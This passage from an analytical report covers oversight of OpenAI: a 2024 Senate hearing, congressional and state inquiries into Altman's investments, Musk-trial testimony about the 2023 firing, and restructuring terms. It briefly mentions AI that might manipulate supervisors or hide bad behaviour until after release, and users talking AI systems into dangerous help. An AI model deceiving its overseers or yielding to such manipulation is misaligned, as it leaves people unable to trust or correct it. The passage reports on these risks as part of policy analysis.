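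Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, and she gave two examples. While planning a major launch, Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of the joint Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI had also launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that the company knew might upstage it. Insiders later raised concerns that OpenAI had not met all its safety commitments before that launch.

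Warren and Trahan had already used the Indian test in their August letter, as The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) reported, and Grassley had already cited the hurried testing of GPT-4o. Toner presented both examples as matters of public reporting. She had no inside view of the GPT-4o launch, which came six months after she lost her board seat. The Indian test happened while she was a director, so she may know much more about it than she told the senators. It is a slightly awkward example of a fragile guardrail inside OpenAI because Microsoft skipped the review, but a safety board is still weak if the company's biggest investor can ignore it.

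Toner's remedy came in six parts:

1. Developers of high-stakes AI would have to disclose information about their training data, tests, risk management, real-world incidents and the systems they use internally.
2. The government would fund research into measuring AI and making it safe.
3. Some AI systems would have to undergo independent audits, and a federal authority could license the auditors.
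4. Employees of AI companies would get stronger whistleblower protection, including clear legal channels for safety concerns that existing law does not cover.
5. Federal agencies would hire more technical experts, and hire them faster.
6. Congress would clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

She also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could phase in, perhaps quickly, as AI advanced. The audit proposal was most clearly aimed at the problem she had described. Companies will not publish everything about their models, and some of it should stay secret, but a vetted auditor can see confidential material and check whether a company's claims are true. Without auditors, she wrote, lawmakers have to rely on what companies choose to tell them.

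None of the six proposals would change how a company like OpenAI governs itself. Toner had been central to the 2023 boardroom crisis, but she did not ask Congress to strengthen nonprofit boards or to limit what investors can do when a board fires an executive they support. This fits her argument that commercial pressure breaks internal guardrails, which implies that a law creating another one would do little good. But it also means that the Senate heard the complaint behind the firing, that the board could not oversee the chief executive, without a proposal for legislation to address it.

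She oversold the package a little in her spoken statement when she said the measures "would in no way impede further innovation". Audits and disclosures take money and staff time, some of which would otherwise go into new products. Her written claim, that targeted rules don't have to slow innovation and can even support it, is easier to defend. As evidence, she cited rules that made banks pay for credit card fraud, after which the banks developed better security. She also argued that people who distrust AI are less willing to buy it, so rules that make it more reliable could raise the companies' revenue.

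Hawley asked Toner about China because earlier witnesses had so often cited it as a reason for Congress to do nothing. Toner called this an all-purpose excuse. She said that China regulates its own AI industry fairly heavily and was struggling with a weak economy and American limits on chip exports. Her points are a good answer to the claim that any rule at all would hand China the lead. They are a weaker defense of a burdensome rule, because how much delay the United States can tolerate depends on how large its lead is.

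### Saunders on speed and security

Saunders had worked at a much lower level of the company. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous abilities but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He feared that it would eventually miss something important. As an example of what it might miss, he cited the ability of OpenAI's new o1 model, announced a few days earlier, to help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

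When Blumenthal asked about incentives, Saunders said safety work was rushed because OpenAI first told customers when a product would ship and only then decided how much safety work to do. He said office politics affected that decision. Toner had described the same pattern, and Saunders had worked under it. His account is hard to check because he named no product. But he left three months before the GPT-4o launch, so he must have been talking about earlier releases. If he is right, OpenAI also rushed safety work before GPT-4o.

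His most specific charge was that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He blamed the company's goal of "maintaining research velocity", which he said made it reluctant to adopt secure systems that created extra work for researchers.

In his written testimony of 2023, Altman had told the subcommittee that OpenAI kept "strict internal security controls" and had built its defences with disloyal insiders in mind. His account and Saunders's are hard to reconcile if they describe the same period, but they may not. OpenAI finished building GPT-4 at least six months before its release in March 2023, and Saunders left in February 2024, so the weaknesses he described existed at some point in those roughly eighteen months. Altman testified in May 2023, about halfway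 through. If the weaknesses were open then, he gave the Senate a misleading assurance, whether or not he knew it. No senator asked Saunders when the weaknesses existed or whether management had known about them. This was probably the most useful line of questioning the senators missed, because they could have used the answers to check one of Altman's written statements against a specific fact.

Saunders also described his old team, the superalignment group, whose job was to find ways of controlling AI that might learn to manipulate its supervisors or hide bad behaviour until after release. He said its members had to work things out as they went along, and that its leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get resources. He gave no figures, but he spoke under oath and in his own name, which makes him a better source on the shortage than the anonymous insiders who had described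 it to the press in May.

Blumenthal later read out the public criticism that Jan Leike, Saunders's former manager, made when he resigned. Saunders agreed with it and said OpenAI was not ready for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. He said the company would first have to keep such a model from being stolen, then stop users from talking it into giving dangerous help. At the time, he said, users could do this with every AI system on the market.

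At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to guess when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders put the odds of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" arriving within about three years at 10 percent or more, though he thought it would probably take longer. He said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. His estimate was of the chance that a system capable of causing a catastrophe would exist by about September 2027, and the odds of an actual catastrophe would be lower. He offered no method for the number, so it is best taken as a sincere report of what a researcher in the field believed, and as his reason for quitting. He did not want to work for a company that failed to take a 10 percent chance seriously.

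### Hawley reads Altman's promises back

Hawley's questions to Toner were the closest the hearing came to investigating Altman. Toner had helped to remove Altman and lost her board seat when he came back, but Hawley began by mistakenly saying that she had left partly because she felt she could not oversee Altman properly. She did not correct him, and nobody at the hearing asked her why the board had fired Altman.

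Hawley then asked her to elaborate on her public statement earlier that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said that one of the processes she meant was the Deployment Safety Board, and she mentioned Microsoft's breach again. She also praised OpenAI's newer Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and handling dangerous models, but was concerned that the company had since reassigned the respected expert it had hired to run that work. She did not say in her sworn answer what Altman had told the directors about the Deployment Safety Board or what was inaccurate about it.

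Hawley then read out Altman's May 2023 assurance about extensive testing, expert reviews and independent audits, and asked Toner whether it was accurate in her experience.

"I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way," she said, according to Hendrix's transcript. "Yes." She thought the real issues were how much is enough, who decides, and what incentives those people have. Once a company has put a commitment into words, she said, carrying it out involves many small decisions. For example, the company might bring in the safety team when it first conceives a product, or hand the team a nearly finished one a couple of weeks before launch and tell them to do their best. She said she wasn't referring to any specific incident at OpenAI. Staff at several companies had told her they wanted outside rules to point to, because that would help them slow down.

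Hawley tried once more, asking whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said it depended entirely on how fast the research moved. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions about its own progress were right, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

Hawley twice gave her a good opening to say that Altman had misled the Senate, and she didn't say it. Her answers were less dramatic but harder for OpenAI to rebut. Altman's promise set no minimum amount of testing, so a company could test one model for six months and another for nine days and describe both as extensive testing. Almost nothing OpenAI did would make his statement false, so proving it true tells the public very little about whether the products are safe.

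The difference also affects what Congress ought to do. If Altman had lied, senators could pursue him for it, and a more honest chief executive might solve the problem. On Toner's account, a more honest successor would face the same competitors and investors and could make the same vague promise in good faith, so only a standard set by someone outside the company would help.

Toner's answer was arguably too generous about the independent audits on Altman's list. Whether testing is "extensive" is a matter of judgment, but a company has either commissioned an audit or it hasn't. Altman's written testimony was more modest than what he said aloud. He wrote that OpenAI engaged outside experts "for feedback", and his main example was a preliminary evaluation of some of GPT-4's abilities by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Toner herself assumed in her third proposal that a rigorous system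 of AI audits did not yet exist. She could reasonably have called the testing claim fair and the audit claim a stretch, but Hawley had read her the whole list at once and asked for one verdict.

It's also hard to know how much confidentiality limited Toner's answers. She told Hawley that she would elaborate as far as she could without breaching her obligations, and Blumenthal acknowledged that she couldn't discuss everything.

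### Dangerous but legal

Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked about protecting whistleblowers, and Saunders described his own departure. He said the exit agreement tied equity to a promise not to criticise OpenAI and barred those who signed it from telling anyone that they had. This secrecy helps to explain why the public did not learn of these contracts until May 2024. OpenAI had already said it was dropping the terms, but Saunders's testimony put a sworn, first-hand description of them on the Senate record.

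Saunders said that employees in this position need to know whom they can talk to in government, and that this person should understand the technology and be able to act on what they hear. He also said that employees need legal protection when they suspect the company is imposing a harm or a risk on society, even if they don't suspect it of breaking the law.

The reason is a gap in ordinary whistleblower law, which the June 2024 open letter that Saunders attached to his testimony had also pointed out. Suppose an engineer learns that her company has cut short its tests for biological risk to meet a launch date. In most industries with dangerous products, skipping a required test is an offence, and the law protects a worker who reports it. In 2024 no federal law required AI companies to run those tests, so the engineer would have no violation to report. If the company fired her for telling Congress,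 whistleblower law might not protect her.

Toner added that uncertainty alone is enough to keep employees quiet, because few will risk their careers on a guess about whether a safety problem is enough of a financial issue for the SEC to protect them. She concluded that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Blumenthal immediately restated the point and called it very important.

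A whistleblowing specialist who attended the hearing agreed, arguing in Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight* that industry-specific protection could have a major effect while regulation lags. The specialist added that sticking to the line between legal and illegal conduct would put off many important issues.

The argument is convincing, but nobody at the hearing proposed a threshold for "risk to society" or said how certain an employee would need to be. Lawbreaking is a definite standard for a court to apply. "Risk to society" could cover anything from a stolen weapons-capable model to a chatbot that an engineer finds too flattering, and AI researchers disagree strongly about which dangers are real. A category that is too broad would leave companies unsure which leaks of their secrets they have to tolerate, while one that is too narrow would leave engineers guessing again about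 whether they are protected.

Toner's first proposal would close part of the gap in another way. If the law required developers to disclose their safety tests truthfully, a false disclosure would be illegal, and an employee who reported it would be reporting an ordinary legal violation. An engineer whose employer honestly disclosed a reckless plan would still need a law that covered the risk itself.

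### Mitchell and Harris on the rest of the industry

Mitchell and Harris had worked at Google and Meta, not OpenAI, so they could say little about Altman. Their testimony was useful because the trouble at OpenAI looked familiar to them, which suggests it was not peculiar to one company or chief executive.

Mitchell said that companies can tell senators they have a safety team, but that these teams are usually absent when leaders make the critical decisions. She attributed much of this to how companies promote people. Employees are promoted for launches but not for preventing scandals, because no one can prove that a scandal would have happened. As a result, she said, people who work on safety rise more slowly and rarely reach positions where they could change the company. Harris had heard something similar early in his time at Facebook, when an acquaintance told him that his election team's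 work sounded interesting but that joining such a team was bad for performance reviews.

Mitchell also described whistleblowing as lonely. She had taught herself when an employee may report a problem and when doing so would breach a confidentiality agreement, because no one at work had explained it. She wanted companies to cover this when they train new staff, and she wanted a government office that workers could call with hypothetical questions before deciding what to do.

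Harris told the senators that both of the safety teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed, and that similar teams had shrunk across the industry. He thought voluntary promises were bound to fail in a competitive market. He gave the example of Facebook, which decided in 2018 to show users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok then drew users with viral videos, and Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win them back with the same sort of video. He also repeated a joke that he said circulated in at least two of the biggest technology companies, in which the companies are running from a bear, the regulator, and each only has to avoid being the slowest.

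Harris's testimony bears on Altman's 2023 call for licences and safety tests. Harris had collected quotations from the heads of AI companies asking for regulation, and said that nearly all of them had asked for it. In California, where he had worked on bills about election deepfakes, he had watched the companies' lobbyists try to turn requirements into suggestions by replacing "shall" with "may". He joked that perhaps the lobbyists didn't talk to their chief executives. A less charitable reading is that a company loses nothing by supporting regulation in general if its lobbyists oppose each actual bill.

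The four witnesses disagreed about AGI. Saunders thought it could arrive in three years. Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and that developers should build systems for specific tasks, which are easier to test and control. Her position is close to Leach's view that much of the talk about future AI at these hearings was speculation. Harris, a sociologist by training, said he had been in rooms full of computer scientists who feared AI would wipe out humanity and had never quite decided whether they were right, but that they wanted nearly the same policies as he did.

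That is some of the best support the hearing offered for legislation, because it means a senator can vote for audits or whistleblower protection without believing in superhuman AI. But the agreement was looser than Harris made it sound. He wanted the government to license AI companies and their systems, as states license doctors, so that a company that broke the rules could lose the right to operate. Toner's six proposals would license only the auditors, a difference that would matter a great deal to a bill's opponents.

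### What the senators asked

Seven senators questioned the witnesses, and only Blumenthal and Hawley asked how OpenAI had behaved.

| Senator | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, chair) | Toner's guardrails; Leike's criticism; whistleblowers; staff incentives; election interference; child abuse images; open models; innovation |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) | Altman's candour with the board and the Senate; whether OpenAI did enough; China |
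| Dick Durbin (Democrat) | Whether government has the expertise to regulate AI |
| John Kennedy (Republican) | Labels and watermarks; licences; liability |
| Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Payment for journalism; election deepfakes |
| Alex Padilla (Democrat) | The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements; how training data affects a model |
| Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Privacy; Meta's use of people's posts; AI that acts on its own |

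Padilla asked about the testing agreements, one of which OpenAI had signed with the AI Safety Institute less than three weeks before the hearing. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreement, though neither had seen its terms. Toner warned that outsiders would find the agreement hard to judge because most of the testing would happen in private, and she advised Congress to ask the institute directly whether it was getting the access it needed.

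The senators spent most of the remaining time on other problems. Kennedy spent much of his five minutes asking Harris how consumers would know they were dealing with a machine. Klobuchar used hers to promote her bills on journalism and elections, and complained that Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, was holding up the election bills. The discussion of AI-made images of child sexual abuse takes up more of Hendrix's transcript than Hawley's entire exchange with Toner about OpenAI.

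The hearing's sharpest exchange between witnesses also came during that discussion, when Harris said that Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data contained images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell said she hadn't known and offered to follow up with him. Two days later, Axios (2024) quoted Harris on the subject in an article about sexual deepfakes. Other coverage led with OpenAI. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* opened with Saunders's warnings, but it too treated them mainly as a forecast about AGI and gave little space to how the company was run.

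None of this was improper. The subcommittee was working on AI as a whole, deepfakes were already hurting people, and several of the senators had bills to promote. Blumenthal said they were "not singling out one or another" company. But this broad focus makes the hearing a poor substitute for an inquiry into OpenAI. Two of the witnesses had authority because of the crisis, and most of the senators used them as general experts on AI.

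### How far the oath helps

Lying under oath is risky, but sworn witnesses can still offer opinions and choose what to leave out. Saunders's statements about the exit agreement and the weak security are the strongest parts of the testimony, because he described things he had experienced and someone with access to OpenAI's records could check them. His forecast and Toner's conclusion about guardrails are informed judgments. Toner could have added most about the events of her time as a director, but she largely kept to what newspapers had already reported.

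A private promise of confidentiality generally does not entitle a witness to refuse a congressional subpoena, so with the committee's backing Blumenthal could have tried to compel Toner's full account and the board's papers. Neither he nor Hawley suggested it. At the hearing, they also did not ask OpenAI to produce anything, including the security records that would have tested Saunders's claim.

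OpenAI's side comes from statements it made outside the hearing. After Leike resigned in May, the company's president and chief executive answered him publicly. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before the idea was popular and had helped to pioneer the science of testing AI for catastrophic risks. Saunders also credited the company with pioneering some of the tests, but disputed whether it used them carefully enough. In his letter to the five senators, which NDTV had reported at the start of August, Kwon gave the company's answers on computing power and exit agreements.

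"OpenAI will say that they are improving," Saunders told the senators, adding that he and other former employees doubted the company would be ready in time. The day before, on 16 September, OpenAI had announced that its safety and security committee would become an independent board committee with the power to delay a launch, chaired by Kolter and without Altman as a member. No one brought this up at the hearing. The change was a serious answer to the charge that nobody inside OpenAI could stop a rushed release, but the company had created it itself, as it had the safeguards that Toner had called fragile, and could later weaken it without asking Congress.

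## Inquiries into Altman's investments and OpenAI's nonprofit status

In May 2026, twenty-one months after Warren and Trahan asked Altman about his investments, a congressional committee chairman with subpoena power raised the issue again. State officials were also dealing with the complaint that private interests had diverted a charity from its purpose. California and Delaware had obtained written terms from OpenAI in October 2025 before letting it change its corporate form. In May 2026, ten other states asked federal regulators to scrutinize its plan to sell shares to the public.

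### Comer's demand for records

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May that his committee was investigating whether people were using nonprofit money to inflate the value of startups. He wanted to be sure that nobody diverted charitable donations to raise the price of companies in which an executive or board member held a stake. He wrote that the results would inform possible legislation on conflicts of interest and on audits of nonprofits and startups.

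After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board reportedly set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts of interest. Comer did not ask Altman to testify, but he requested a briefing from the company's top lawyer or another officer responsible for the committee. He also requested every document since 2015 about the committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, including policies it had since replaced. He gave OpenAI until 22 May to meet both requests.

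Comer might learn the most from the policies OpenAI had before November 2023. If they required officers to disclose their investments, Altman may have broken a rule. Otherwise, the directors who complained of knowing too little could have added that requirement themselves.

Comer was in a stronger position than anyone who wrote to OpenAI in 2024. He had the subpoena, and because he was running a committee inquiry, giving him a misleading answer would have carried a legal risk.

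Comer's explanation of the 2023 firing was less well supported. Citing a Wall Street Journal article from April, he wrote that the board had asked Altman to step down because of how little it knew about his investments. Business Today (2026) summarised the same article more cautiously, reporting that directors were uneasy about how little they knew and that some of those who voted to remove Altman felt unable to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. Comer presented some directors' worry as the board's reason. Warren and Trahan had done something similar in 2024 when they attributed the firing partly to commercial haste.

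Comer's concern about donated money also applies poorly to OpenAI. Musk, an important early donor, gave $38 million over several years, while the investment that most troubled Comer was about $500 million. By then, OpenAI had raised far more from investors than it ever received in gifts.

The nonprofit could still lose money on a bad deal. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that during the Musk trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers put the nonprofit's stake at $200 billion. That is a little under a quarter of the company, which was then valued at $852 billion. If OpenAI overpaid for a startup by $100 million, the nonprofit would bear a little under $25 million of the loss and the other shareholders the rest.

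### Helion and the limits of recusal

Comer's main example was Helion Energy, a Washington state company with no revenue that is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. Altman became its chairman in 2015 and put $375 million into a $500 million funding round in 2021. He confirmed in court that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire.

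The Journal had reported that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation of $5.4 billion, and given OpenAI about 1.4 percent of the company. Altman's own stake would have risen on paper from $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion, although he would have sold no shares and received no money from OpenAI.

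An investment can inflate a private company's valuation because people use the price paid for a small stake to value the rest. The gain might never turn into cash, and $35 billion could even prove cheap if fusion works. But Altman had a very large personal interest in OpenAI paying a high price, while OpenAI's interest was in paying a low one. Comer also cited the Journal's report that the idea "unnerved" some employees, who stayed out of an internal chat channel about it because they feared their messages might end up in court.

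Altman's defence is that he recused himself from the decision. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked what that covered, Altman said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He said OpenAI had never bought power from Helion, and that a 2024 agreement only gave it the chance to do so later. He left Helion's board in March 2026. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he left to let the two companies explore future partnerships.

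By his own account, Altman's recusal began late. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported his testimony that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. A chief executive who proposes and recommends a deal has already influenced the decision, even if he recuses himself from the vote. Altman also said that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went into securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this while chairing Helion, which hoped to sell energy.

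Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director until 2023, testified that the board knew Altman and Brockman had a financial interest in Helion when it considered a large energy agreement, and that neither man voted. She still had a bad feeling about the deal, which she called a "major bet on a speculative technology", according to Local News Matters (2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and was not a neutral witness, but her testimony about disclosure helped Altman. The old board may have known about his interest in Helion but known little about his other investments.

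A court exhibit now gives a better picture of that portfolio. It listed nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, in which Altman's holdings at the end of 2025 came to more than $2 billion. Reuters described several of them:

| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | A 2024 agreement on future energy |
| Stripe (financial software) | $633 million | A deal, with no details given |
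| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | A deal, with no details given |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (online forums) | None; he had sold it | A 2024 content deal |

The size of a deal does not reliably indicate how serious a conflict of interest is. Altman's stake in Cerebras, which has a $10 billion contract with OpenAI, is a tiny part of his fortune and probably gave him little reason to favour the company. The Reddit deal is more troubling because he took part in the negotiations while holding Reddit shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under the threat of legal action, that the board wanted him in the negotiations because he knew the most about the matter, and that the board kept the final say.

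### No public result

Wieder reports in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that OpenAI's representatives did not immediately respond to questions about Comer's letter. No reply to the letter appears to have become public by 22 May or since, nor any subpoena, committee report or bill from the inquiry. OpenAI may have replied privately, since companies often brief committee staff that way. But the public still does not know which deals the audit committee has reviewed or whether it has ever turned Altman down.

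The best available evidence on how the new safeguards work comes from Bret Taylor, who has chaired OpenAI's board since Altman's return. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* reported his testimony that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies. Taylor was under oath and in a position to know, but he was also defending his own supervision of Altman. The written policy or the committee's minutes would be better evidence.

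### Ten attorneys general and the share sale

On 12 May ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about Altman. The other nine represented Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The Wall Street Journal's first story, which Infinity Compliance reposted as *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, named only six of the states.

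The attorneys general were writing about OpenAI's planned initial public offering, its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Once those shares trade, funds that track the market will have to buy them. State pension schemes that invest through such funds would then be "forced buyers", the attorneys general wrote in a passage quoted by Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Retired teachers, for example, could end up owning a small part of OpenAI without anyone having decided that it was a good investment.

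The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and wanted OpenAI to disclose its executives' conflicts and transactions in full. They also asked the SEC for more details about the 2023 firing and about how OpenAI keeps Altman's interests in check. The SEC declined to comment.

They argued, as Comer had not, that because Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, his fortune depends less on how OpenAI does than on how his other companies do. When he told the Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity stake in OpenAI, it sounded reassuring because it suggested that he had no financial reason to rush. But having no shares in OpenAI and $2 billion in its business partners gives him some unusual incentives.

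Even the statement about equity is now in dispute. Tech Brew reported that Altman admitted at the trial that he had an indirect stake in OpenAI through an investment by the startup incubator Y Combinator, and that Molo suggested he had misled the senators. In a court filing, Altman's lawyers accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Holding a stake through a fund is different from owning OpenAI shares, but a senator trying to find out whether Altman stood to profit from the company would probably have wanted to know about it.

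The share sale may reveal more than either letter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed its registration papers confidentially with the SEC in June 2026. It must publish them before selling shares, and securities rules require companies to disclose significant transactions in which their executives have a material interest. Investors can sue over a false or incomplete disclosure, which gives OpenAI a stronger reason to be candid than a congressional letter with a two-week deadline does.

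A separate group of states began investigating OpenAI that June over possible harm to users, not Altman's investments, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

### What the Musk trial revealed about the firing

The Oakland trial put far more about the 2023 firing on the record than Congress has. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, and his lawyers tried to show that the people who had supervised Altman could not believe what he told them.

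At the Senate hearing in 2024, Toner repeated that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes but did not say what he had told them. She gave details in her recorded testimony in the Oakland case, saying that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the joint Deployment Safety Board and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one. She also said that she "was used to the board not being informed about things".

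Murati described a similar episode. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth, she said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

Sutskever, who had first taken his concerns to Toner, confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

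None of them blamed the firing mainly on Altman's investments. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Her account supports WilmerHale's finding that trust had broken down and fits Comer's explanation poorly.

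It also makes the dispute over whether the firing was about safety seem less important. WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of concern for the safety of OpenAI's products, but some of the statements they had stopped believing were about safety reviews. If a board can't rely on what its chief executive says about a safety review, it has a safety problem even if the model is harmless.

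David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk, similarly said that a nonprofit's board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He had earned at least $300,000 from Musk's side by then, and he assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts.

Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and rejected his former colleagues' description of him. He said he returned to OpenAI because he was willing to "run back into a burning building" to save the company and its mission. The directors who removed him had their own reputations to defend, and Musk's lawyers chose which parts of the recordings to play. But Murati and Sutskever had both worked closely with Altman, and Sutskever eventually supported his return, so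 it is hard to attribute all of the testimony against him to a grudge.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whom to believe. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the verdict did not resolve whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". That overstates the verdict, since a jury can find that a lawsuit was filed too late without deciding anything about its motive.

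Comer used very little evidence from the trial. He wrote the day after the jury heard from McCauley, but the only new evidence he used was about Brockman, who owns stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund. Comer could have made more of these holdings, because Brockman chaired OpenAI's board until the day it removed Altman. If Brockman already had them in 2023, he had a financial interest in Altman's other ventures while chairing the board that supervised Altman. Comer did not specifically ask when Brockman acquired the holdings, and he did not mention the testimony about safety reviews.

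### The California bill that became a bill about aircraft

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have given up control. Early in 2025, long before the trial, Diane Papan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, proposed a bill, AB 501, to stop nonprofits that develop AI from converting into for-profit businesses. It would have applied to very few organisations, and OpenAI was the obvious target.

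In April 2025 Papan replaced the entire text of AB 501 with provisions on aircraft liens, which are claims on a plane that secure an unpaid debt. California legislators often reuse a bill for an unrelated purpose, but it is not clear why she dropped the original proposal. The bill no longer concerned OpenAI, and its original restriction never became law.

The bill was a response to the planned conversion and would have done little about the governance crisis of 2023. It would have protected the nonprofit's legal control over the business, but that control had not been enough for the old board.

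### The terms California and Delaware obtained

The decision then lay with two attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI is based, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both had authority over OpenAI's charitable assets. It was mainly campaigners who raised the firing with their offices. The Markup (2025) reported that the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to both of them repeatedly after the firing, arguing that OpenAI no longer operated like a nonprofit. The group wrote in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that this had been clear "at least since November 2023".

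In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) blamed much of the opposition on rivals who would profit if it failed and accused Musk of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation".

Bonta and Jennings let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025. These were the main terms on safety and control:

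- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the charitable mission and not the shareholders' profits.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the foundation and can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer.
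- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not also directors of the company.

OpenAI's founding document now bars directors from putting profit ahead of the mission in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, called this rule "a critical foundational requirement". At most companies, a director who delays a profitable product has to justify the delay to shareholders. The terms are also firmer than the voluntary commitments of 2023, because OpenAI agreed to them with officials who can sue it.

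### Would the terms have helped the 2023 board?

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had no easy way to deal with a single risky launch short of a fight with the chief executive. A committee that can halt a release would have helped with that part of the board's problem, because it gives directors a smaller power that is easier to use. Kolter's testimony that the committee has delayed releases suggests that the power is real.

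Getting accurate information is harder. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings, so he has a better chance of noticing that a model is about to skip a review, but he still depends on what executives tell the board. If Toner and Murati are right, Altman misinformed people about which reviews a model needed, and an observer could hear the same inaccurate statement as the directors.

The terms don't address the reason the firing failed, which was that staff threatened to leave en masse. The foundation could face the same threat today. Molo raised this at the trial, where he questioned whether the nonprofit could really fire OpenAI's executives and produced messages that Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, exchanged the weekend after the firing, according to Askhoma's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. The attorneys general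 can't order engineers to stay, but they could have asked for a foundation board more clearly separate from the company. Under the terms, two separate directors are enough, and Altman sits on both boards.

The terms on safety and control do not cover Altman's investments either, so OpenAI still handles those under its own unpublished policy. Neither Bonta nor Jennings appears to have cited the 2023 firing as a reason for the terms. They were negotiating over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and they mostly protected the nonprofit's legal position in it.

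A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has since asked Bonta to go further. It cited the trial evidence and asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the share sale. It also wants him to check whether the foundation's governance protects it well enough against conflicts of interest. Bonta has more time to sue than Musk had, because California law gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over the misuse of charitable assets.

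OpenAI's best defense is the value of its nonprofit's stake. Altman testified that he did not believe he "could have taken any other actions to get $200 billion into a nonprofit", and one of the company's lawyers asked Schizer whether a lack of funds had kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that the charity could have had more if its board had done its duty, since he thought it had given up value to Microsoft and others without properly assessing what it got in return. Both claims can be true, but the size of the foundation's stake is little evidence of whether the foundation could overrule Altman, which the old board had struggled to do.

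### The charge that the inquiry is partisan or helps Musk

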